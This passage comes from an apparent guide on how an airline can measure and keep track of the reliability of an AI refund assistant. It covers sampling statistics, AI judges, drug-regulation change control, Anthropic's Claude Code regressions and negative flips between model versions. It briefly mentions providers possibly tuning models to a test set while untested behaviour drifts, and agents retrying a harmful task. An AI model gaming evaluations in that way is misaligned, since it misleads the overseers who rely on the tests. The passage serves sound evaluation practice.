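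Suppose the airline makes its 600 cases from 60 fare problems, each worded ten ways. They would count as about 78 independent cases with the higher *ρ* and about 450 with the lower one. If the airline found no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be roughly 3.8% or 0.67%, and neither is low enough. A sample with no serious errors can't show how they cluster, so the airline would have to estimate *ρ* from earlier versions or from less serious mistakes. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical spread for others to within 3% in most arrangements.

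The same problem can affect a published result. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning plain English into engineering models passed all 604 tests, and concludes that its failure rate is below about 0.5%. Each test paired a prompt with one of four language models. If every prompt went to all four, there were only 151 different prompts, and the true upper limit on the failure rate could be a good deal higher.

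### Repeated runs

An airline's assistant with 94% accuracy might get the same 94% of questions right every time, or it might have a 94% chance of getting each question right. Staff can't distinguish these cases by asking each question once. In the first case, the airline can find the topics the assistant gets wrong and send questions about them to human agents. In the second, two passengers with identical tickets may get different answers, and if staff asked each question five times, the assistant would get all five answers right for only about 73% of questions.

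Repeated runs matter even more for agents, which take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and only 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 0.5% in all five, so it did handle some tasks reliably.

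*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to the refund assistant. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. Each model attempted each task five times. If a model succeeds in a share *q* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2q − 1)². The score is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0.04 if the model succeeds three times out of five. Average consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Merely rewording the request also made many models do worse. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

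The airline part of the study used only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the original 50. An airline that writes its own test will probably make similar mistakes. The study also relied on an AI judge to identify violations, and its latest models date from mid-2026, so newer ones may do better.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these minimums before testing begins and running more tests where mistakes are more serious. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers ambiguous instructions, as well as the model's randomness, as causes of inconsistency. If an agent answers the same refund question differently each time, the fare rule may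 be badly written.

Repeating questions is no substitute for adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Sixty questions asked ten times therefore give a less precise score than 600 different questions. The airline should use a different conversation for each of its 600 reviews and save repeats for past cases where a wrong answer would be expensive.

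A passenger who wants an undeserved refund can also keep trying, and the risk then depends on what happens after each failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyze a harmful task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests at each step. From these results, they can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in use than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

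### When an AI model does the reviewing

Reviewers are expensive, so the airline may want another model to grade all 20,000 conversations a week. Such a judge misses some errors and raises some false alarms. If it catches a share *s* of serious errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound conversations, then

share flagged = f + (s − f)p

and the airline can solve this for *p*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, together with a wider margin of error, because *s* and *f* are themselves estimates from conversations that people have also graded.

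When errors are rare, the wider margin can make even a perfect assistant likely to fail. Suppose the judge catches 80% of serious errors and flags 1% of sound conversations. It will flag 1.0% of conversations from a perfect assistant and 1.4% from one at the airline's limit. To tell the two assistants apart, the airline has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that allows for this uncertainty. If people have graded 1,000 sound conversations and 50 faulty ones, and the judge then grades 20,000, the assistant passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 0.86%. A perfect assistant would therefore fail more often than not, although it would certainly have passed a review of 600 conversations by careful people.

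Lee and colleagues compared AI judges with human review. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise result than spending the same human effort on direct review. On an easier benchmark, one did. Judges help most when about half the answers are wrong and least when errors are rare. By their formula, when 0.5% of answers are wrong, a judge would have to grade more than 99.5% of both good and bad answers correctly to beat direct review.

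An AI judge is more useful for choosing what people should read. If the error rate were at the limit, the judge in this example would flag about 280 conversations a week, and staff could check them all. False alarms would then waste time but not distort the count. If staff confirm 40 serious errors and the judge catches 80%, the true number is about 50, or 0.25% of conversations. But if it catches only 40%, the true number is 100, which is at the limit. The airline therefore needs people to read a random sample of unflagged conversations too. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one AI judge caught 75% to 98% of violations, depending on the type, so missing one in five is realistic.

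### Failure rates too low to test

At 200 reviews a week, 30,000 clean cases would take nearly three years. Some systems have to meet far stricter limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical software. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

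*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that no available method could justify claims of ultrahigh dependability. Testing takes too long, and adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, is not enough to make up for the missing tests. At NASA the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, do not remove the need for excessive testing. They also challenged the hope that separately written programs would fail independently, so that if one failed, another could still work.

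One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. If an airline has run a similar assistant for years, that record might reasonably count as 300 clean cases, half of what it needs. Prior evidence can therefore matter a great deal when the limit is a 0.5% failure rate. When the limit is one failure in a billion hours, prior evidence would have to replace nearly all of the three billion failure-free hours required, and nobody can measure whether it deserves that much weight. Littlewood and Strigini's later research agenda, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, still listed a more rigorous use of evidence about how software was made among the field's needs.

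Changing the design is a more convincing reply. *Design for Validation* proposes building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. The airline could use ordinary code to answer the 90% of questions that need only a fare code and a table. If engineers can prove that this code is correct, only the other 10% need sampling. The overall error rate then stays below 1 in 10,000 if the model errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its own conversations, and showing that takes 3,000 clean cases instead of 30,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general rule that proving all but a fraction *w* of cases safe multiplies the necessary testing by *w*.

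The airline could also add a checker that blocks any answer contradicting the fare code. Multiplying the two failure rates would be risky, because the main system and the checker might both misread the same exception. John Rushby and Littlewood found that if the checker is so simple that it may have no faults, one can instead multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the checker has any fault. A failure rate of 0.5% and a 2% chance of a faulty checker give 1 in 10,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this design makes the calculation simple arithmetic, though someone still has to justify the 2%.

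*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a newer way to estimate how often rare failures occur. The method takes a model before and after safety training, exaggerates the difference between the two versions in the unsafe direction until failures become frequent, then calculates back to the real rate. About 1,000 graded runs were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires the probabilities that both versions assign to every possible next token, so it suits a model's developer better than an airline that rents the model.

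### Months without complaints

Three months and 260,000 conversations without a complaint could be better evidence than 600 reviews if passengers notice errors and report them. If a share *c* of serious errors leads to a complaint, the absence of complaints implies that the serious-error rate *p* multiplied by *c* is below 3/260,000. With one complaint for every 100 serious errors, *p* is below about 0.12%, well below the limit. With one for every 1,000, *p* could be as high as 1.2%, more than twice the limit. If passengers never notice the errors, the absence of complaints provides no evidence about *p*.

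Wrong refusals are the errors passengers are least likely to notice. The airline can estimate *c* for these errors by finding past cases in which its human agents wrongly refused passengers and counting how many of those passengers complained.

Automatic alarms can be silent for equally bad reasons. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. In 100 test conversations, its automatic gate reported no failures, while people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate reacted only when the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes set off the gate. Before the airline counts quiet weeks as evidence, it should run some known errors through a test copy of the assistant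 and check that an alarm goes off.

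## Deciding which changes need new evidence

The airline has to decide which changes to the refund assistant call for new evidence, and how much. If every edit restarted the count of 600 clean reviews, correcting one telephone number would take up three weeks of its reviewers' time. But without any restarts, the airline would soon be calling an assistant stable that nobody had tested. Drug makers have the same problem after approval, because they buy bigger mixers, switch ingredients and open new factories, and they can't repeat a phase 3 trial each time.

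### Three levels of change to a tablet

*Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), one of the FDA guidances that the industry calls SUPAC, sorts changes to ordinary tablets and capsules into three levels. The examples below all concern the manufacturing process.

| Level | Likely effect on the product | Example | Tests | Report to the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
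| 1 | Probably none that anyone could detect | A new mixing time within the approved range | Only the usual checks on each batch | In the next annual report |
| 2 | Could be significant | A mixing time outside that range | A comparison of how fast old and new tablets dissolve; a long-term storage test | In a supplement filed when the company makes the change |
| 3 | Probably significant | Pressing dry powder into tablets instead of first wetting it to form grains | The same comparison, more storage tests and a study in people | In a supplement that the FDA must approve first |

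The dissolution comparison has a numerical pass mark. Laboratory staff measure how much of the drug has dissolved at several times, using at least 12 tablets of each version. If *R* and *T* are the percentages for the old and new tablets at each of *n* times, then

f₂ = 50 log₁₀ { 100 / √[1 + (1/n) Σ(R − T)²] }

Identical results give a score of 100. A constant gap of 5 percentage points gives about 65, and a gap of 10 gives just under 50. The FDA treats a score between 50 and 100 as a sign that the tablets are similar, so a company knows beforehand how much difference is too much.

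In the Level 3 study, volunteers take both versions on separate occasions and researchers compare the amounts that reach the blood. A company may skip this study if it has already shown that its laboratory results predict what happens in the body.

SUPAC also keeps small changes from adding up. At Level 1, a company may change the filler by up to 5% of the tablet's weight, always measured from the approved recipe. If it raises the filler from 40% to 45% one year and to 50% the next, the second change counts as ten points and falls under Level 2. The airline should likewise compare each new version with both the previous version and the reference version. Suppose the reference version makes serious errors in 0.30% of conversations and each monthly edit adds 0.03 percentage points. Each increase would be too small to notice, but the seventh would bring the rate to 0.51%, above the limit.

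The rules are stricter for drugs such as warfarin and lithium, whose useful dose is close to a harmful one. For these drugs, many ingredient changes that would otherwise be Level 2 are Level 3. The airline could likewise require more evidence for changes to refund eligibility than for changes to the assistant's greeting.

Most of the SUPAC guidances date from 1995 to 1997. In March 2026, the FDA asked for comments on them in *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry*. The agency still supports sorting changes by risk but is considering an update, partly because some of its later guidances may conflict with SUPAC. It also asks whether companies can readily tell which level a change belongs to. If that is still in doubt after thirty years of experience with tablets, the airline should expect to sort some changes wrongly and should record its reasons for each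 classification.

### Biological drugs before and after a change

Biological drugs, such as antibodies, are harder to control than ordinary tablets because companies often grow them in living cells, the molecules vary, and even slight changes to the process can affect the drug. For these drugs, the FDA follows an international guideline, *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

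Under Q5E, the manufacturer first works out what the change could affect and decides how similar the old and new products must be, then measures both. The products must be highly similar but need not be identical, and the manufacturer has to know enough about the drug to be confident that any remaining differences will do no harm. If laboratory tests provide that assurance, the manufacturer doesn't need a new trial. Studies in animals or patients are needed when doubt remains, either because the laboratory methods could miss an important difference or because they have found one that might be harmful. The FDA warns that once laboratory tests have found a potentially harmful difference, more laboratory data will probably not resolve the doubt.

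This is a closer model for an AI update than a first drug approval is. The maker of a new drug has to show that it works at all, whereas an update follows a version that people have already tested, so the main question is how much of the old evidence still applies. Small changes to a language model can also have unpredictable effects, as they can in a cell culture.

But Q5E works only if the manufacturer knows which measurable properties matter. For many drugs, decades of research have linked laboratory properties to effects on patients. The easiest properties to measure in the refund assistant's replies are length, wording and tone, but these may be poor guides to whether a reply is correct. "Your fare is refundable" and "Your fare is non-refundable" use almost the same words, while two correct replies may share hardly any. The airline should measure correctness directly. Both versions of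 the assistant can answer 600 stored questions in an afternoon, although people still have to grade the replies.

Q5E also cautions that routine quality checks alone are generally not enough to judge a change, because manufacturers choose them to confirm that the usual process is working. A result within the limits can still be suspicious. If the assistant's serious error rate stayed between 0.20% and 0.25% for months and then rose to 0.40% after an update, the airline should investigate, even though 0.40% is below its limit. Some differences take time to appear. For instance, a trace of an enzyme that breaks down proteins may become evident only as the drug degrades in storage.

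### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI often expect to retrain their models after approval. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for specific changes in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a maker that follows an authorised plan does not have to submit a new application for each change. The FDA described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025.

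A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes, which should be few and specific. The modification protocol explains how the maker will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance. The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change and the combined effect of all the changes. The FDA wants the maker to compare every new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the failure and abandon the change.

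The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still catches nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained monitor also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application to claim that ability, because the plan included no way to test it. Likewise, the refund assistant counts as stable only for the uses in its record.

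Fibresolve, a product with an authorised plan, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After the FDA authorised it in 2024, its maker, IMVARIA, built a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The two versions agreed on 290 patients. The totals imply that, of the other ten, version 2 was correct for eight and version 1 for two.

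Version 2 easily met the plan's requirement that it be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, but that margin was generous. A true drop in detection from 41% to 32% would have counted as no worse, even though the software would then find over a fifth fewer patients than before. IMVARIA trained neither version on these 300 patients, but it had already tested version 1 on them, so this was not a fresh test.

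Few makers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The consultancy Innolitics counted 30 of 295 (10%) for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*. The two counts may cover different kinds of approval, so the share has not necessarily fallen. Researchers who looked at 2023 to 2025 called the low use a missed opportunity, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

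One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes its maker can foresee. The airline can foresee that it will revise its refund amounts, but not how its provider's next model will behave. "Switch to whatever the provider offers next" is too vague to be a specific modification. The FDA is still working out how to treat language models. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests rerunning benchmarks after a modification and raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another.

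The airline can still write a plan for its most predictable change, a change in refund amounts. Each time, two people who know the fare conditions could write 20 questions about the new figures. The assistant would have to answer all of them correctly and answer the stored questions on other topics without any new serious errors. The main risk is that the search step will keep fetching the old page, so an engineer would first remove that page and confirm that it was gone.

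### Substantial modifications and triggers

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, to pass a conformity assessment, which is a check that they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the start do not require a new assessment.

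The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites this regulation as the digital omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed the omnibus partly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so companies should not rely on the Act's original timetable. The concept of a substantial modification is still in use. A November article, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, describes such a modification as a reason for a new assessment and adds that the cost of assessment leads many makers to sell AI devices that never change. The EU now proposes to allow change control plans under its medical device law as well.

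A refund assistant is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the airline can use this test without being bound by it. The test is sensible but vague, because somebody still has to find out whether a change affected anything important. For general-purpose models, the Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the software around a model. For example, rewriting the system prompt uses no training compute, so it could never reach the threshold.

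Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A capability trigger requires the provider to repeat the full evaluation when a change shifts benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount. A component trigger requires the provider to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to something around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the search step, a tool or the amount of reasoning.

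The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider only has to know that it changed something. The other two depend on measuring the right behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours matter and where to set the thresholds, and they admit that providers might tune their models to the test set while behaviour outside it drifted. They suggest changing the tests regularly and keeping some secret, which should help but won't remove the problem.

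### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the software around its models, none of which altered the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

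On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the program handled conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. When a user came back, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug made it keep deleting that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, so it repeated itself and used tools strangely. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner.

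The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

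On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

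Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish them from the usual ones. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the trouble looked like a general, uneven decline. Detailed user reports eventually let the company find the causes.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also continues the ablations and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Changes meant for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might make the product less capable will get a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the exact public version instead of one with experimental features.

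### Whether small edits have small effects

Anthropic altered one default setting, made a mistake in one efficiency feature and added two sentences to a prompt. Users noticed the results, even though most reviewers would have thought the changes minor. This is good evidence against using the size of an edit to decide whether to test it.

However, Anthropic gives no figure for the harm done by the first two changes. The 3% drop came from one of an unstated number of tests, and a company that runs enough tests will see some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop. The case also became known because things went wrong. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between 10 and 20 April, so Anthropic was probably making other changes all the time, and most of them may have done no harm. The case therefore doesn't show how often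 a small edit has a large effect.

A three-point drop in accuracy could matter a great deal to the airline. Suppose a new line in the instructions lowers the refund assistant's accuracy from 94% to 91%. The assistant would then give 600 more wrong answers a week. If one wrong answer in 15 is a serious error, serious errors would rise from 80 a week to 120, which is above the limit of 100.

SUPAC can treat small changes leniently because the FDA drew on university research into how manufacturing affects tablets. Chemists understand why a 2% change in the filler is small. No similar research links the number of words in an instruction to its effect, and a single sentence in the system prompt can influence every conversation. Edits can also interact. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update included several changes that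 had seemed beneficial but worked badly together. SUPAC's levels don't settle such cases either, and the FDA tells companies that make several changes at once to ask for advice.

Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would have covered the prompt line and the reasoning setting, since both are on their list. Their list does not include how much of its earlier reasoning a model keeps, so the trigger might have missed the caching change. The trigger also requires only disclosure. Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning setting, but the product still got worse for them. The airline should therefore treat a component change as a reason to test, and should not assume its list of components is complete.

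### Sorting the refund assistant's changes

What a change can affect is a better guide than its size to whether it needs new evidence. Routine tests are enough if an engineer can show that the change cannot alter what the model reads, how it reasons or what it tells passengers. They are also enough for a change that the airline planned in detail, with tests written in advance, such as a revision of refund amounts. Comparing old and new answers would help little in that case, because the correct answers have changed.

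Any other change to a use the airline has already tested needs a comparison between the new version and the reference version, even if the change is meant only to improve speed or cut costs. The caching change was meant to save time and money, and a similar fault in the refund assistant could affect a passenger who leaves the chat to find her booking number and comes back an hour later.

The assistant should return to experimental status when the airline has no evidence about what passengers are now using. This happens when the assistant gets a new task or a new kind of user, because the reference version never did that job, or when the provider replaces the model before the airline has tested the replacement. The airline can restore stable status once it has the missing evidence.

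Comparisons take time, so the airline should collect its small edits and release them together, perhaps once a month. If a batch of five edits fails, engineers can rerun the comparison five times, leaving out a different edit each time. This will usually identify a single bad edit. If two edits each cause the same fault, removing either one would leave the fault in place, so the engineers would have to remove edits in pairs.

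| Change | Effect on stable status | Evidence the airline needs |
|---|---|---|
| New colours for the chat window | Keep after routine tests | Messages still send and display correctly |
| A corrected telephone number in the page footer, which the model never sees | Keep after routine tests | Somebody rings the number |
| New refund amounts, as the change plan allows | Keep after routine tests | All 20 new questions answered correctly; no new serious errors on the stored ones |
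| One new line in the system instructions | Keep only after a comparison | Both versions' answers to the stored questions, including topics the line should not affect |
| A lower reasoning setting | Keep only after a comparison | The same, with extra cases that depend on several fare rules at once |
| A new limit on how much of a conversation the software keeps | Keep only after a comparison | Long conversations, including some that resume after an hour |
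| A new snapshot or a fine-tuned model, with the old one still running | Keep only after a comparison | A full comparison, including tasks that fine-tuning may disturb, and a fresh sample that supports the 0.5% limit |
| The provider sends requests to a model the airline has not tested | Return to experimental | The same evidence as for a new snapshot, before the status resumes |
| Permission to issue refunds | Return to experimental for this task | Separate stages and a separate switch for the refund tool |
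| Service in Spanish | Return to experimental for these conversations | Spanish cases, checked by people who know both the language and the fare conditions |

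## Comparing a new version with the old one

Suppose an engineer adds a line to the refund assistant's instructions, turning version 14 into version 15. This kind of edit requires a comparison with the reference version. If the old version scored 94% and the new one scores 95%, you can't tell from those two scores how many answers got worse or whether the gain was due to chance.

### The same thousand cases

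The airline runs both versions on the same 1,000 past cases. Graders score every reply without knowing which version wrote it, and each case falls into one of four groups.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 |

A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. This example has 30 negative flips and 40 improvements, so the number of correct answers rises from 940 to 950.

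The uncertainty comes from the 70 cases that changed. If *b* is the number of improvements, *c* the number of negative flips and *n* the number of cases, the change in accuracy is d = (b − c)/n and its 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n]

This gives a change of +1 point, with an interval from about −0.6 to +2.6. If the airline had instead tested each version on its own 1,000 cases, the interval would have been wider, from −1.0 to +3.0, because one set might have contained harder questions.

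The interval includes zero, so the airline can't claim that the new version is better. The exact McNemar test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses for comparisons like this one, treats each changed case as a coin toss. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur about 28% of the time.

However, the airline only needs evidence that the new version is not meaningfully worse, and the lack of a significant difference is not such evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a test may find no difference because it was too small. It is better to set a non-inferiority margin beforehand, which is the largest loss that still counts as no worse. The new version passes if its whole interval lies above that loss. With a margin of one point, version 15 passes because the lower end of its interval is −0.6. With 250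 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.3 to +4.3 and it would fail.

Some passengers are worse off even when the new version passes. At 20,000 conversations a week, about 600 that the old version would have got right will now go wrong, while about 800 will improve. These are mostly different people, so the improvements don't help most of the passengers who now get wrong answers.

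The update did not cause all of those 600. If the assistant had the same 94% chance of being right on every question, running the same version twice would produce about 56 negative flips and 56 improvements per 1,000 cases. Real assistants are probably more consistent than that, but the airline should run the old version twice to check. If there are 25 negative flips between those two runs, most of the 30 are probably random variation.

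### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of two points because that is about the smallest drop in score its 2,000 test items can rule out. This is honest, but it bases the margin on the size of the test instead of how much harm the errors do. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement.

The airline has such a requirement. It allows fewer than 100 serious errors a week. If the old version makes 80, or one for every 15 wrong answers, and that ratio holds, a one-point loss of accuracy would add about 13 and bring the total to 93. A two-point loss would bring it to 107. One point is therefore a defensible margin, but two points is too many.

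A tight margin needs a large test. If 7% of cases change, as they did here, a new version exactly as good as the old one has only a 22% chance of passing with 1,000 cases. Raising that to 80% takes about 5,500 cases. The airline could use fewer cases if it asked each question several times and averaged the grades, since some of the changes are random. It should not widen the margin after a disappointing result.

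The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 cases included several wordings of each fare problem, the airline would need the version of the test that *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives for related cases.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole AI systems by their costs and benefits, sets fixed limits on the most severe harms, and no benefit elsewhere can offset a breach. The airline should treat its limit on serious errors the same way. The 40 improvements might be better links to claim forms, while the 30 negative flips might include six wrong refusals. Those six would put serious errors at 0.6% of cases, above the airline's limit, even though accuracy had risen. Somebody should therefore read every negative flip, which would take five hours for 30 flips at ten minutes each.

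### Negative flips between model versions

A new model can change far more answers than one new line of instructions can. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives negative flips as a share of the questions the older model got right. The airline's 30 negative flips are 3.2% by that measure.

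| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
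| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

The newer model was more accurate overall in 29 of these 30 comparisons. On GSM8K, Gemma's accuracy rose by almost 36 points, but the new model failed 4.9% of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

The highest rates probably overstate the danger to the airline. On GPQA the models did little better than guessing, so many of the older model's correct answers were lucky guesses that the newer one did not repeat. The refund assistant is more like Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, which answered about 91% of the questions correctly. Its successor missed 2.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 had got right. The models are also small, and the newest dates from April 2025.

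Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested more recent models. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. For each prompt, they changed only the model. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash produced negative flips in 4.8% of cases with a short prompt, and in 11.5% with a more complicated prompt that made the model work through a list of questions about each passage.

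Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini produced negative flips in 28.0% of cases with the short prompt. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all cases. The older model graded 56% to 60% of cases correctly, and losing 28% of those could lower accuracy by only about 16 points, whereas accuracy fell by more than 20. The newer model therefore misgraded nearly half of the cases that the older one had graded correctly.

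In October, Google automatically moved its customers from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the smallest change the researchers highlight. With the short prompt, this change produced negative flips in 2.3% of cases. At that rate, the refund assistant would have about 460 negative flips a week. Some of the flips may be random. The researchers ran each Gemini model three times on part of the data and got almost the same overall accuracy, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions between runs.

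Going back to an older model also breaks some cases that the newer one got right. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced negative flips in 6.7% of cases, and moving back produced them in 21.8%. If the airline rolls back version 15, it recovers the 30 lost cases but loses the 40 improvements.

Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting negative flips, the questions an old model answers correctly and its update gets wrong. The signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two models rated the same text. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a negative flip as riskier than another case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. But nobody knows which questions those are in live use, and across all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparing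 the two models helped more often on code and harder mathematics, though not for every pair of models. No signal was best everywhere, and combining them rarely helped.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This caught 40% of the negative flips in one of three trials, but overall accuracy clearly improved only in a different trial, by 1.8 points. The old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. The method requires running both models, and many of the signals need access to their internal workings, so it doesn't suit an airline that rents a model its provider may soon retire.

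### Compatibility gates

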